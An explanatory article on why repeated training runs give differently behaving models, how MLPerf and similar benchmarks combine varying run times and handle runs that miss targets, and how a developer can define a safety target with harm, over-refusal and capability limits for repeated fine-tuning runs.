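# Reporting how reliably repeated training runs reach a safety property

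## Why repeated training gives different models

Training a neural network involves chance, so a developer who repeats a training run with the same data and settings usually gets a different model. The two models' average scores tend to be close, but they can answer many individual questions differently. One may meet a safety requirement, such as refusing to help with a crime, while the other does not. A claim that a training method produces safe models is therefore incomplete unless it says how often the method does so.

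### Recipe, run, seed and checkpoint

Suppose a developer wants her chat model to refuse harmful requests. She collects 10,000 requests and pairs each harmful one with a refusal and each harmless one with an ordinary, helpful answer. She then fine-tunes the model, which means she continues its training on this smaller dataset. She stops after three passes through the examples (three *epochs*).

A researcher's *recipe* is everything she would hold fixed if she repeated the training: the starting model and its architecture, the data, settings such as the learning rate, the training procedure and the stopping rule. A *training run* is one complete execution of that recipe. The *seed* is a number she picks for each run. Software uses a formula to turn the seed into a long, random-looking sequence of numbers, so the seed sets the run's controlled randomness. A *checkpoint* is the set of weights,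 the numbers that training adjusts, at one moment of one run. If she uses five seeds and saves the weights after each of three epochs, she has one recipe, five runs and fifteen checkpoints.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used this layout to measure how much of a model's safety training survives ordinary fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each of two small open models on each of two harmless instruction datasets for five epochs, saved a checkpoint at every epoch, and repeated each run with five seeds.

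### Where the randomness comes from

A network trained from scratch starts with random weights. Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, but many methods add new ones. LoRA, a common method, freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices beside them, some of which start at random values. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the random seed set only those starting values and the order of the data.

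The order of the data affects the final model because training adjusts the weights after every small batch of examples, and each adjustment depends on the weights produced by the previous one. Some training recipes also use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The model samples each word at random, favoring more probable words, so two runs produce different answers and then learn from them. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), a study of failure disclosure under reinforcement learning, a new retraining seed changes both the shuffled order of the prompts and the random sampling of responses.

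The last source of variation is rounding. Computers round after nearly every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With numbers kept to three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real hardware keeps far more digits, but it also splits long sums among many parallel workers and may combine their results in whatever order they finish. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) reports that repeating one parallel sum ten times gave five different answers, which differed only in the last two of seventeen digits. All ten answers were the same when the order was fixed.

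Training amplifies discrepancies this small, which would be harmless in most software. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained an image classifier, then trained it again with every source of randomness held fixed and a single weight changed by the smallest step that 32-bit numbers allow. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three, though both finished at about 90%. Across their ordinary repeated runs, the standard deviation of accuracy was only about a quarter of a percentage point, yet two models typically disagreed on more than a tenth of the test images. Two safety-trained models could likewise refuse the same share of harmful prompts but fail on different ones.

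How long a run stays this sensitive is less settled. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that tiny disturbances early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this effect fades quickly as training goes on. Summers and Dinneen kept their runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs and still saw nearly the full variability. The two findings may be compatible, since Summers and Dinneen then let the randomness continue to the end of training.

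Researchers have also tested which source of randomness matters most, and have mostly found that any one of them alone causes about as much variation as all of them together. Summers and Dinneen varied initial weights, data order, image augmentation (random crops and flips) and low-level arithmetic one at a time, with 100 runs for each. The standard deviation of accuracy was between 0.22 and 0.25 points in each case, and 0.26 when they varied everything together. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) has a similar result for a language model of 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of its final loss (the error that training minimises) was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did, though each figure comes from only five models.

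The contributions therefore don't add up the way separate errors would. *The FID Lottery* (2026) retrained an image generator under different seeds and found that the variances from training noise, initial weights and data order sum to about 1.3 times the variance when all three vary together. Some evidence suggests that short training is different. When *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained an image classifier for a single epoch, varying one source alone gave 25–40% less variance than varying all three. Fine-tuning is often short, so a developer who wants to see the whole spread should vary every source.

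### Why fixing the seed does not fix the result

The seed determines the random numbers that the software draws, but not the order in which a graphics processor finishes its additions. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) removed all the controlled randomness from a training procedure and compared hardware. Repeated runs gave identical predictions on an ordinary processor, but on a graphics processor the weights diverged within 100 steps. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a small network 1,000 times with identical inputs and one operation whose order could vary, and got 1,000 different sets of weights, all with similar loss.

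How much same-seed runs differ depends heavily on the setup. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026), a rerun gave the same score as the run three weeks earlier, even though the code had changed in between. In *LODESTAR* (2026), a reinforcement learning study, repeating a run on the identical training file moved the average score by 0.0010, while changing the seed that built the file gave a standard deviation of 0.0054. This was a single repeat, so it shows only that the same-seed gap can be small. By contrast, *The FID Lottery* retrained its generator 24 times with every seed fixed, and the final weights differed by about 5–6% of their overall size. Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, saw considerable variation in how long a Go-playing program took to train under a fixed seed. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically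 Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that pretraining language models again from the same seed produced clearly different models.

Developers can make training more repeatable if they accept slower runs. Summers and Dinneen found that switching off the order-dependent operations in one widely used library reduced speed by about 15%. That helps on one machine with one version of the software. The documentation for PyTorch, a standard training framework, warns that identical seeds may still give different results on different platforms or releases (*Reproducibility*, 2026). One reason is that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics chip and an Apple one turn the same seed into three different sequences of random numbers, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues explain in *OPEN-1B* (2026). They rebuilt the arithmetic, the random numbers and the data order so that anyone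 can replay any step of their training run, bit for bit, on several kinds of hardware. This made training about five times slower than a well-optimised version.

Exact repeatability helps with debugging and audits, but it doesn't tell the developer in the example what her recipe usually produces. Rerunning with the same seed gives her the same checkpoint, so she has to change the seed and train again to learn what else the recipe can produce. If she later corrects a single training example, the instability that Summers and Dinneen measured means she effectively gets a new random draw, even with the same seed.

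### Run-to-run variance and measurement noise

A safety score can also vary for one fixed checkpoint. This *measurement noise* comes from the model's sampled responses, the choice of prompts and the judge, which is often another model that labels each response as a refusal or not. *Run-to-run variance* is the variance of the result across training runs of the same recipe.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured the noise alone. He tested four fixed models on 876 harmful prompts, each under 20 sampling settings, and a judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial answer or compliance. The label changed at least once on 18–28% of prompts, depending on the model. Even at temperature zero, where the model takes its most probable next word, the label changed on 5–12% of prompts across five repeats. Larsen attributes these changes to graphics processor arithmetic and to the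 judge. Many such flips cancel out in an average, so a flip rate of 20% does not mean the overall refusal rate moves by 20 points.

An invented example shows both kinds of variation. The developer trains her refusal model three times, using a different seed for each run. She then tests each final checkpoint three times on the same 500 harmful prompts, sampling new responses each time. She wants the model to refuse at least 97% of the prompts.

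| | Evaluation 1 | Evaluation 2 | Evaluation 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 98.2% | 97.6% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| Run B | 94.4% | 95.2% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Run C | 97.0% | 96.4% | 97.0% | 96.8% |

Measurement noise makes the scores within a row differ by less than one point. The row averages span 3.2 points, mostly because of run-to-run variance, though they still contain a little measurement noise, which a variance formula can subtract. Run A passes every time, run B never does, and run C is so close to the threshold that whether it passes depends on which responses are sampled. Because she used the same prompts throughout, the table doesn't include the noise that a different choice of prompts would add.

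If she had evaluated only run A, three times, she would have seen three similar scores and might have concluded that the recipe was reliable. The table has nine scores but only three training runs, so the sample size for judging what the recipe produces is three. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* likewise never counts prompts or sampled responses as separate training runs.

Fraser and colleagues made both measurements on real models. They scored one fine-tuned model five times at each epoch, and separately scored the models from five seeds. The largest gap between seeds came after four epochs, when one model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests and another fulfilled 82%. Some of that gap is measurement noise, because they sampled the responses at a temperature of 0.7. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* used greedy decoding, which removed the randomness in the responses, and found that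 the variance from training was roughly twice the sampling variance that papers usually report.

A test with too few prompts cannot show whether repeated training produced different models or the scores differed by chance. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) trained and tested one safety configuration twice and got refusal rates of 20% and 40%. The test had only ten prompts, so the rates differed by two responses, and the two training runs may have been equally good.

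The variation between seeds also depends on what is measured. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model for refusal with two seeds, a setup close to the example here. The largest difference between seeds was 0.023 in the rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts, but 0.080 in the rate of refusals on harmless ones.

### What a result is a claim about

A *checkpoint claim* is a statement about one trained model, such as "This model refuses 98% of these prompts." A *recipe claim* is a statement about what new runs will give, such as "This training produces models that refuse 98% of these prompts." In the table, the first example is true of run A and the second is false. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) made the same distinction in *The MultiBERTs*, between an "artifact" and the "procedure" behind it. Many published findings about the language model BERT rested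 on a few released checkpoints, and it was unclear which findings were about BERT's design and which were accidents of one run. Sellam's team trained 25 new copies so that others could check.

A hospital that installs one model needs the checkpoint claim. Its patients will only deal with that model, so testing that exact checkpoint on more prompts, with more sampled responses, is more useful to the hospital than results from other training runs. It doesn't matter if the supplier trained three models and picked the best, provided it retested that model afterward, because a top score is partly luck. The claim no longer applies once the supplier swaps in a retrained version.

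The developer who will retrain next month needs the recipe claim, because run A's 98% gives her little idea of whether the next run will resemble A or B. Strictly speaking, new data makes a new recipe, so even a well-supported recipe claim is only the best guide she has to that run.

Researchers who compare two training methods need recipe claims about both, because one run of each can favour either method. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning under two objectives, with three seeds each, and measured an effect it calls behavioural dependence. The accuracy objective gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the faithfulness objective gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The second seed alone would have shown a large advantage for faithfulness, and the third alone would have shown an advantage for accuracy.

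Many projects can do only one training run, and a report of that run is still useful if it is honest about its limits. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) lists its seeds, notes that it did not enforce deterministic arithmetic, and warns that its confidence intervals "do not describe variation across training runs."

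## How training benchmarks report time to a quality target

Companies that build training hardware had to deal with run-to-run variance well before safety researchers did. Their customers want to know which machine will train a network faster, but the same machine can take 50% longer on one run than on another when only the seed changes. MLPerf Training, a benchmark suite that dates from 2018 and now belongs to the industry consortium MLCommons, has a fixed procedure for combining these times into one number. That number is a fair estimate of how long training usually takes but a poor guide to how often it fails, which a safety team would care about more.

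### Why benchmarks time the whole run

Throughput, the number of examples a training machine processes per second, does not show how long the machine takes to reach a quality target. A submitter can easily raise throughput by choosing a larger batch size, as Dell's *MLPerf Training introduction* points out. The weights then change fewer times per epoch, and the network may need more epochs. Mattson and colleagues report that ResNet-50, a standard image-classification network, needed about 64 epochs to reach its target accuracy with batches of about 4,000 images and could need more than 80 with batches of about 16,000, which added about 30% to the computation. Less precise arithmetic also raises throughput, but the resulting loss of accuracy may not appear until tens of epochs into training.

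DAWNBench, a competition that Stanford researchers ran from November 2017 to April 2018, measured time to accuracy, which is how long a system took to train a network to a set accuracy on images held out of training. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the right label had to be among the network's five best guesses 93% of the time. By the end of the competition, entrants could reach this target in under 30 minutes, and later submissions took less than three.

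An entry like that might be the luckiest of many attempts. For *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018), Coleman, Kang and colleagues therefore reran the top entries, in most cases five times each. The *coefficient of variation* of the training time, the standard deviation divided by the mean, ranged from 2.3% to 12.2%. (They define it as the variance divided by the mean, apparently by mistake, since that ratio would not be a percentage.) The coefficients for the official MLPerf results from 2018 were similar, generally below 7%, although some translation entries that used many processors went above 14%.

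Training time is the number of epochs multiplied by the time per epoch, so Coleman and colleagues could check which of the two was varying. They did this for some of the largest MLPerf entries:

| Task and network | Epochs to reach the target | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification (ResNet) | 82 ± 0 | 4.6 ± 0.01 |
| Object detection (SSD) | 53.6 ± 4.2 | 6.3 ± 0.03 |
| Object detection and outlining (Mask R-CNN) | 14.4 ± 0.8 | 310.0 ± 2.9 |
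| Translation (GNMT) | 4.2 ± 0.4 | 39.2 ± 1.0 |
| Translation (Transformer) | 7.2 ± 2.1 | 56.2 ± 0.4 |

The hardware was very steady, with time per epoch varying by less than 3%, but the relative variation in the number of epochs was up to 45 times as large. Only the ResNet entry took the same number of epochs on every run. Most of the variation in the hardware benchmark's results therefore came from randomness in training, which a faster machine would not have removed. This is also a reason to report epochs or training examples alongside hours, which depend on the machine.

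Measuring time to a quality target tempts entrants to tune a system until it does well on one held-out set. Coleman and colleagues tested for this on 2,864 new photographs collected from Flickr. Networks that entrants had optimised for speed did about as well as, or better than, an ordinary pretrained ResNet-50 on these photographs.

### The MLPerf procedure

DAWNBench let entrants change the network, the training method and the hardware, so it was hard to tell which of these accounted for a fast time. MLPerf's *closed division* addresses this by requiring every submitter to train the same network in a way that is mathematically equivalent to a published reference program. Submitters may adjust only a short list of settings, such as the batch size and the learning-rate schedule, so the repeated runs in a closed-division result all use nearly the same training method.

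MLPerf's organisers first choose a quality measure for each task and set a threshold near the best published results. In the first round, the ImageNet threshold was 74.9% accuracy, counting only the network's top guess, and a Go-playing program had to predict 40% of the moves in human reference games. Lower thresholds would have required less computing, but Mattson and colleagues decided against them because accuracy varies much more between runs early in training, and because a low threshold could hide shortcuts that damage the finished model. They set some thresholds slightly below the published results, partly so that training would reach them consistently.

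MLPerf runs rarely miss their targets, partly because the organisers chose targets that training can reliably hit. But the developer who needs 97% refusals can't lower her threshold just because some of her runs miss it.

The clock starts when the system first touches any training or validation data, and it stops when the model reaches the target on the validation data. Mattson and colleagues leave three kinds of work out of the time:

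- starting up the system, including diagnostics on each machine;
- building and compiling the model, up to a limit of 20 minutes;
- converting the raw data to a more convenient format, which people do once and then reuse for many runs.

The benchmark excludes up to 20 minutes of compilation from the reported time because its datasets are small by industry standards. A large system can finish some of the tasks in minutes, so compilation would take up a much larger share of the total than in a commercial training run. The 20-minute limit discourages compilers that are too slow to use in practice. Submitters are also not allowed to move training work into the data conversion, for example by preparing all the random image crops in advance.

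The submitter then repeats the run a set number of times, drops the fastest and slowest times, and averages the rest. Statisticians call this a *trimmed mean*. With *n* times sorted from fastest to slowest, t₁ to tₙ, the score is

(t₂ + t₃ + … + tₙ₋₁) / (n − 2).

An early table of MLPerf reference times shows how it works. The table seems to date from about 2018, since it includes speech recognition and sentiment analysis, and neither is among the seven tasks of the first round. The times appear to be in seconds, which would make each speech-recognition run four to six days long. The five speech-recognition runs, sorted by time, were:

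| Seed | Time | Used in the trimmed mean? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 344,806 | No (fastest) |
| 1 | 405,780 | Yes |
| 4 | 412,417 | Yes |
| 3 | 450,667 | Yes |
| 2 | 532,790 | No (slowest) |

The three middle times add up to 1,268,864, so the trimmed mean is about 422,955. The mean of all five is 429,292. The sample standard deviation (dividing by *n* − 1) is about 69,200, which makes the coefficient of variation about 16%. The table uses the median, 412,417, as its reference value.

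Trimming made little difference here because the fast run and the slow run nearly balanced each other. It mattered more for the translation task in the same table, where four seeds finished within 1% of one another, at around 112,000, and the fifth took 149,175. The trimmed mean is 112,285 and the ordinary mean is 119,558. The trimmed mean is probably better for comparing two machines, because one unlucky seed has little to do with the hardware, but someone planning a training budget would want to know that one run in five took a third longer than the rest.

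That information is still available outside the score, in the log files of the training runs. Each MLPerf submission includes these files, which record time stamps and the quality score at each evaluation, and MLPerf publishes them along with the code. Coleman and colleagues could calculate coefficients of variation for the official results because those results included the separate runs.

The tasks have changed a great deal since 2018, and most of the recent additions are language models. The latest round, version 6.1, came out on November 16, 2026, and covers reinforcement learning after pretraining (Koparkar, 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*). Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* identifies the new benchmark as Qwen3.5-397B trained with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. Developers also use reinforcement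 learning to train safety behaviour, so this benchmark is closer to a safety team's work than the older ones, although it is still meant to measure speed.

### How many runs

Mattson and colleagues chose the number of runs based on how much the reference programs varied. They required five runs for vision tasks, so that 90% of entries from the same system would fall within 5%, and ten runs for all other tasks, so that 90% would fall within 10%. An entry is a whole score, after trimming and averaging, and single runs vary more widely.

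The rule can be worked backwards to see how variable the organisers took single runs to be. The mean of *n* runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one run. If the scores follow a bell curve, 90% of them lie within 1.645 of those standard deviations from the centre. Suppose "within 5%" means 5% either side of the long-run average. Then

1.645 × σ/√5 = 5%, so σ ≈ 7% for vision tasks;

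1.645 × σ/√10 = 10%, so σ ≈ 19% for the others.

This ignores the trimming, which changes the answer slightly. Both values are plausible given the data above, where Coleman and colleagues measured 6.7% for one ResNet entry and the speech-recognition seeds give 16%.

The paper may have meant a narrower range. MLCommons' results page for the suite, *MLPerf Training*, puts the variation in imaging results at very roughly ±2.5% and in the others at very roughly ±5%, half the paper's figures. If the paper's "within 5%" referred to the full width of the range, the two sources agree, and the values of σ fall to about 3.4% and 10%. MLCommons doesn't say what share of results its ± figures should cover, so they can't be treated as confidence intervals. They still suggest that a 3% difference between two language-model results could easily be luck.

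Later rounds did not keep to five and ten runs. Dell's table for version 3.0 lists a minimum of 40 runs for a medical image segmentation task and three for a large language model. Dell attributes the differences to how much the result varies, how much a run costs, and how likely a run is to converge (reach the target).

Cost is clearly why the largest models require so few runs. The benchmark based on Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, needed at least 256 graphics processors per submission when it joined the suite in version 5.0. MLCommons asks for three runs and reports the median, which matches the trimming rule because dropping the fastest and slowest of three runs leaves only the middle one. Using fewer runs does make the result less precise. Three expensive runs are no more informative than three cheap ones with the same spread, and the same limit applies to a safety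 team with a large model and a budget for three runs.

### Reducing the variance itself

The organisers can also make the runs vary less, as MLCommons (2026) did for a benchmark added in version 6.0 of the suite, released on June 16, 2026. The benchmark trains GPT-OSS 20B from random weights. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a small router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few specialised sub-networks called experts, so only 3.6 billion of the model's 21 billion parameters are active for any one token. A run ends when the validation loss falls to 3.34, at which point the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely ones.

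In early tests the coefficient of variation was about 15%. MLCommons gives a hypothetical example of two runs that need 170,000 and 250,000 training samples purely by chance. With that much variation, readers could not tell whether a faster result came from a better machine or from chance. A task force made three changes that reduced the coefficient of variation to below 5%.

In one change, the task force fixed the validation data to the first 1,024 samples, unshuffled. The program had been reshuffling the validation set at every evaluation, so the measured loss varied with the text used. Since a run ends as soon as the measured loss reaches 3.34, an easy sample could end a run early and a hard one could prolong it. The change reduced this measurement noise without changing how models were trained. The fixed sample may still be easier or harder than average, but everyone is tested on the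 same one.

The task force also changed a constant in Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient (*m*) and one of its squared gradient (*v*). In simplified form, each update is

learning rate × m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a small number that stops the division from blowing up. Take a weight that has had almost no gradient, with *m* and √v both equal to 10⁻⁷. With ε at 10⁻⁸, a common choice, the fraction is about 0.91, so the weight takes nearly a full step on very little evidence. With ε at 10⁻⁵ the fraction is about 0.01. The task force found that the smaller constant made runs of this model diverge from one another too much, and it switched to the larger one, which the suite's Llama 3.1 8B benchmark already used.

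The last change set the standard deviation of the random initial weights, which are centered on zero, to 0.008. MLCommons says this prevents variance caused by different starting points. Runs presumably still start with different weights drawn from the same distribution, so part of the effect may be to make different submitters' runs comparable.

The new ε and the new initial weights both changed the training, so the low variance is a property of the new recipe, not the original. MLCommons gives only the combined improvement, from 15% to under 5%, so it's impossible to say how much of the original spread came from the models and how much from the test. The task force could have found out with fairly little work by saving checkpoints from the early runs and scoring them again on the fixed validation set. A developer whose safety scores vary too much should probably do that before changing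 the training.

Some scatter remains because the program evaluates the model only once every 12,288 samples. If a run reaches the target just after one evaluation, the program does not record it until the next. For runs of 170,000 to 250,000 samples, the interval between evaluations is 5–7% of the run, as large as the coefficient of variation the task force was aiming for. More frequent evaluations would shorten the interval but use more computing time.

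Starting from a partly trained model also reduces variance, since it skips the unstable early phase. The GPT-OSS task force decided against this to spare submitters a download of many gigabytes. The Llama 3.1 405B task force first tried a checkpoint trained on 32 billion tokens, but when it resumed training from there several times, the learning curves varied too much. It concluded that a model of this size was still in a very early phase of training after 32 billion tokens.

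The task force then turned to Meta's finished model, which was stable but had little left to learn from the benchmark's text. So the task force replaced the model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, with one from another model. The new tokenizer has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens instead of 128,000, and the benchmark times how long the model takes to adapt to it.

Starting every run from a shared checkpoint makes the comparison fair, but the measured variance then includes only the randomness introduced after that checkpoint. The same limit applies when a developer fine-tunes one base model with five seeds. Her results describe fine-tuning from that base model, and another pretraining run might have produced a base model that behaves differently.

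In the Llama 3.1 8B benchmark, MLCommons shuffles the training data to introduce variability, but keeps the validation data in a fixed order so that every run is evaluated the same way. A safety study can do the same by varying the training seeds while holding the test prompts and the judge constant.

### Reference convergence points

A submitter could also get a fast time by reaching the target in suspiciously few epochs, through an unapproved change to the training method or a lucky choice of seeds. The time would then be a poor measure of the machine's speed. MLPerf guards against this with *reference convergence points*, which record how long the reference program takes to reach the target at given settings. A presentation by Kanter shows that they were part of the suite's standard method by 2021.

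According to Dell, the check is meant to catch submissions that converge faster than the reference, which sets a lower bound on the number of epochs. No upper bound is needed, because a submission that converges slowly already gets a worse time.

Since both sets of runs vary, the check has to allow for chance. In earlier rounds MLPerf's rules used a one-sided *t*-test at the 5% level. Such a test rejects a submission if its average is so low that runs of the reference recipe would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. How much extra speed gets through depends on the variance. Suppose there are 20 reference runs and 10 submitted ones, all with the same standard deviation σ. The largest gap that passes is

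1.70 × σ × √(1/20 + 1/10) ≈ 0.66σ.

If σ is 15% of the mean, a submission can converge almost 10% faster than the reference without failing, but only about 3% faster if σ is 5%. The GPT-OSS task force's work would therefore make cheating easier to spot and legitimate scores more precise.

MLCommons has also corrected times instead of rejecting them. According to its results page, when a submission converged in fewer epochs than the reference did with the same settings, MLCommons scaled the result to the expected number of epochs. For example, if the reference needs 20 epochs and a submission reaches the target in 18 epochs and 90 minutes, its corrected time is 90 × 20/18 = 100 minutes. This removes the benefit of converging quickly by luck and keeps the benefit of fast hardware. The correction would make no sense for a safety property, because the aim there is to measure the learning itself.

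### What happens to runs that miss the target

A run that stops before reaching the target has no finishing time. Statisticians call its result *censored*, meaning only that reaching the target would have taken longer than the run lasted. Benchmarks that report an average usually leave such runs out, within limits.

In earlier rounds, MLPerf's rules let a submitter treat one non-converging run as the slowest and drop it, but a second such run invalidated the result. For the medical segmentation task's 40 runs, submitters dropped the four fastest and four slowest, and up to four runs could fail to converge. Other MLCommons suites have also based their scores on runs that converge. *MLPerf HPC* (2021), a version for scientific computing, requires submitters to run each benchmark to convergence a specified number of times. MLCommons' *Science Benchmark Policy Draft (Training)* (2021) has an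 optional measure in which a submitter trains many copies of a model and times the whole group. The submitter may remove stragglers afterwards, as long as enough copies remain and all of them have converged.

AlgoPerf, another MLCommons benchmark, handles missed targets differently. It compares training algorithms instead of hardware, using a range of tasks that it calls workloads. Most training algorithms need tuning, so under one set of rules the algorithm must tune itself during the timed run, and under another each submission gets several attempts with different settings. In the first competition, five of these attempts made up one *study*, and the organisers ran five studies for each workload. They took the fastest successful attempt in each study and then the median of the five times. An attempt that did not reach the target within the time limit counted as taking infinitely long.

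A median can include infinite times because it only requires putting the times in order. A submission gets a finite time on a workload if at least three of its five studies succeed, and a study succeeds if any of its five attempts does. A submission could therefore miss the target in 22 of its 25 runs and still get a finite time. Those misses wouldn't reflect only run-to-run variance, though, because the attempts within a study also use different settings.

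To combine workloads, AlgoPerf divides each submission's time on a workload by the best time of any submission. For every factor τ from 1 to 4, it finds the share of workloads on which the submission was within τ times the best time, then averages those shares to get the final score. A submission earns full credit for a workload where it was fastest. If it took twice as long as the best, it earns (4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or two thirds. It earns nothing if it took at least four times as long or never reached the target, so missing the target lowers the score by the same amount as being very slow. Readers can check which happened in the training logs, all of which are public, according to MLCommons' *AlgoPerf*.

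Coleman and colleagues are unusual in publishing both the share of runs that succeeded and the variation in training time. All but two of the DAWNBench entries they reran reached the accuracy target every time. The two exceptions both used progressive resizing, which starts training on small images and moves to larger ones. One reached the target in four runs out of five, the other in three out of five. The variation in training time did not indicate which entries would miss the target. The entry with one failure had a coefficient of variation of 5.3%, while two entries that never failed had 9.2% and 12.2%.

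Under the one-failure rule, the entry with two failures would have been invalid. The entry with one would have passed, and its score would not have shown the failure, because the rule discards the slowest run whether or not it reached the target. In the speech-recognition example, the trimmed mean would still have been 422,955 if the slowest run had never reached the target.

Passing is also weak evidence that failures are rare. If each run of a recipe has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of at most one failure in five runs is

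0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.92.

With a 20% chance of failure per run, the recipe would still pass 74% of the time. In both cases the published score would be a typical time for the successful runs, which may be all a buyer comparing machines needs. The developer with the refusal model would have to count the failures in the logs.

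## Defining a safety property as a target that a run can reach or miss

Before the developer can count failed runs, she has to decide exactly what counts as a failure. In MLPerf, the target can be a single number, such as a validation loss of 3.34. "Refuses harmful requests" is harder to define, because the result depends on which requests she sends, how the model samples its responses and who judges them. A *safety target* is a safety measurement together with the threshold and conditions that a run must meet. She should write down the full target before the first run starts.

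### From behaviour to budget

The developer first decides which behaviour to measure. So far she has wanted the model to refuse at least 97% of harmful prompts, but a model can also respond safely without refusing, for instance by explaining why a plan is dangerous. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models and measured both compliance and harmfulness. The models generally complied with more requests than they answered harmfully, and for the smallest model the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a refusal label and a harmfulness label disagreed on about 11% of 91,090 responses. The developer mainly cares about harm, so she replaces her refusal requirement with a limit on *harmful compliance*, meaning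 responses that give substantial help with a harmful request.

The choice of prompts can reverse a result. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school maths problems, it ended up safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* drew a new subset of one test for each seed by default, which adds variation from the choice of prompts to the differences between runs. The developer uses one fixed set of prompts and keeps it out of the training data. Chang and colleagues dropped 194 prompts that appeared to overlap with their training data.

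The sampling settings include the temperature, the maximum length of a response and the number of responses per prompt. Fraser and colleagues found that their Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, while their Mistral models showed no clear difference. Chang and colleagues drew 20 responses of up to 512 tokens to each prompt at a temperature of 1.0, and scored the prompt by the share that were not refusals. A stricter rule would fail the prompt if even one of the 20 complied. If each response has a 1% chance of complying, the prompt scores 1% on average under the first rule, and its chance of failing under the second is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

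She needs to record the judge's name, version and settings. Writing her own policy into the judge's instructions may not be enough to make it apply that policy. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested judge models in five languages and found that their labels mostly followed a built-in boundary between safe and unsafe, even when the instructions gave a different one. She is better off choosing a judge whose boundary is already close to hers.

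The researcher should base the threshold on how much harm the model's users can tolerate, whereas MLPerf could pick late, stable thresholds that training reliably reaches. She then decides how often to test during training and how long a run may last. Without a limit on length, no run could be counted as a failure, because it might still reach the threshold later.

Her complete definition might look like this:

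| Choice | Definition |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Giving substantial help with a harmful request |
| Prompts | 1,000 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones that look harmful, all absent from the training data and from earlier tests; the same set for every run |
| Sampling | One response per prompt, temperature 0.7, at most 512 tokens, no system prompt |
| Judge | One named version of a judge model at temperature zero, with a correction for its errors |
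| Threshold | Harmful compliance at most 2%; refusals of harmless requests at most 5%; scores on a general knowledge test and a writing test no more than 2 points below the starting model's |
| Evaluation interval | Every 30 steps, on 200 fresh harmful prompts, for monitoring only |
| Training budget | 600 steps, which is three epochs in batches of 50; the checkpoint at step 600 decides |

A run succeeds if its final checkpoint meets every limit in the threshold row. A researcher who changes the recipe after seeing the results needs new test prompts, because she has tuned the recipe to the old ones.

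### Why one limit is not enough

A model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero but is useless, and the cap on refusing harmless requests rules it out. XSTest, a common test for such refusals, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, in the way that asking how to kill a frozen computer program resembles asking how to kill a person. *Safety for Whom?* found that refusals of harmless prompts varied most between seeds, so runs may well miss this cap more often than the limit on harm.

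The capability floor protects against safety training that damages the model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts the weight changes from fine-tuning to preserve the original safety training. On school maths, ordinary fine-tuning gave their larger Llama model 68.5% accuracy and 6.9% harmful responses. The safest SafeLoRA version cut harmful responses to 2.5%, but accuracy fell to 49.7%. A second version had 3.2% harmful responses and kept accuracy at 67.8%. Both versions pass a harm limit of 4%, but a developer who chooses the safer one loses almost 19 points of accuracy compared with ordinary fine-tuning. If the target also includes an accuracy floor of 65%, only the second version passes.

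A floor on one narrow task can miss serious damage. In the same experiments, models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions started answering the safety prompts with single letters too, and the judge flagged many of these letters as unsafe. One Qwen model answered 87% of the science questions correctly after this training, yet its measured harmfulness had risen from 27% to 49%. With a perfect judge, the model would have looked very safe, because a single letter rarely gives any harmful help. Both results would be misleading, so the developer's floor includes a writing test.

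Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring *perplexity* alongside safety. Perplexity is how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and it tends to be high for gibberish. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* counts a response as a refusal only if its perplexity is below 50 and its first 400 characters contain a standard phrase such as "I cannot".

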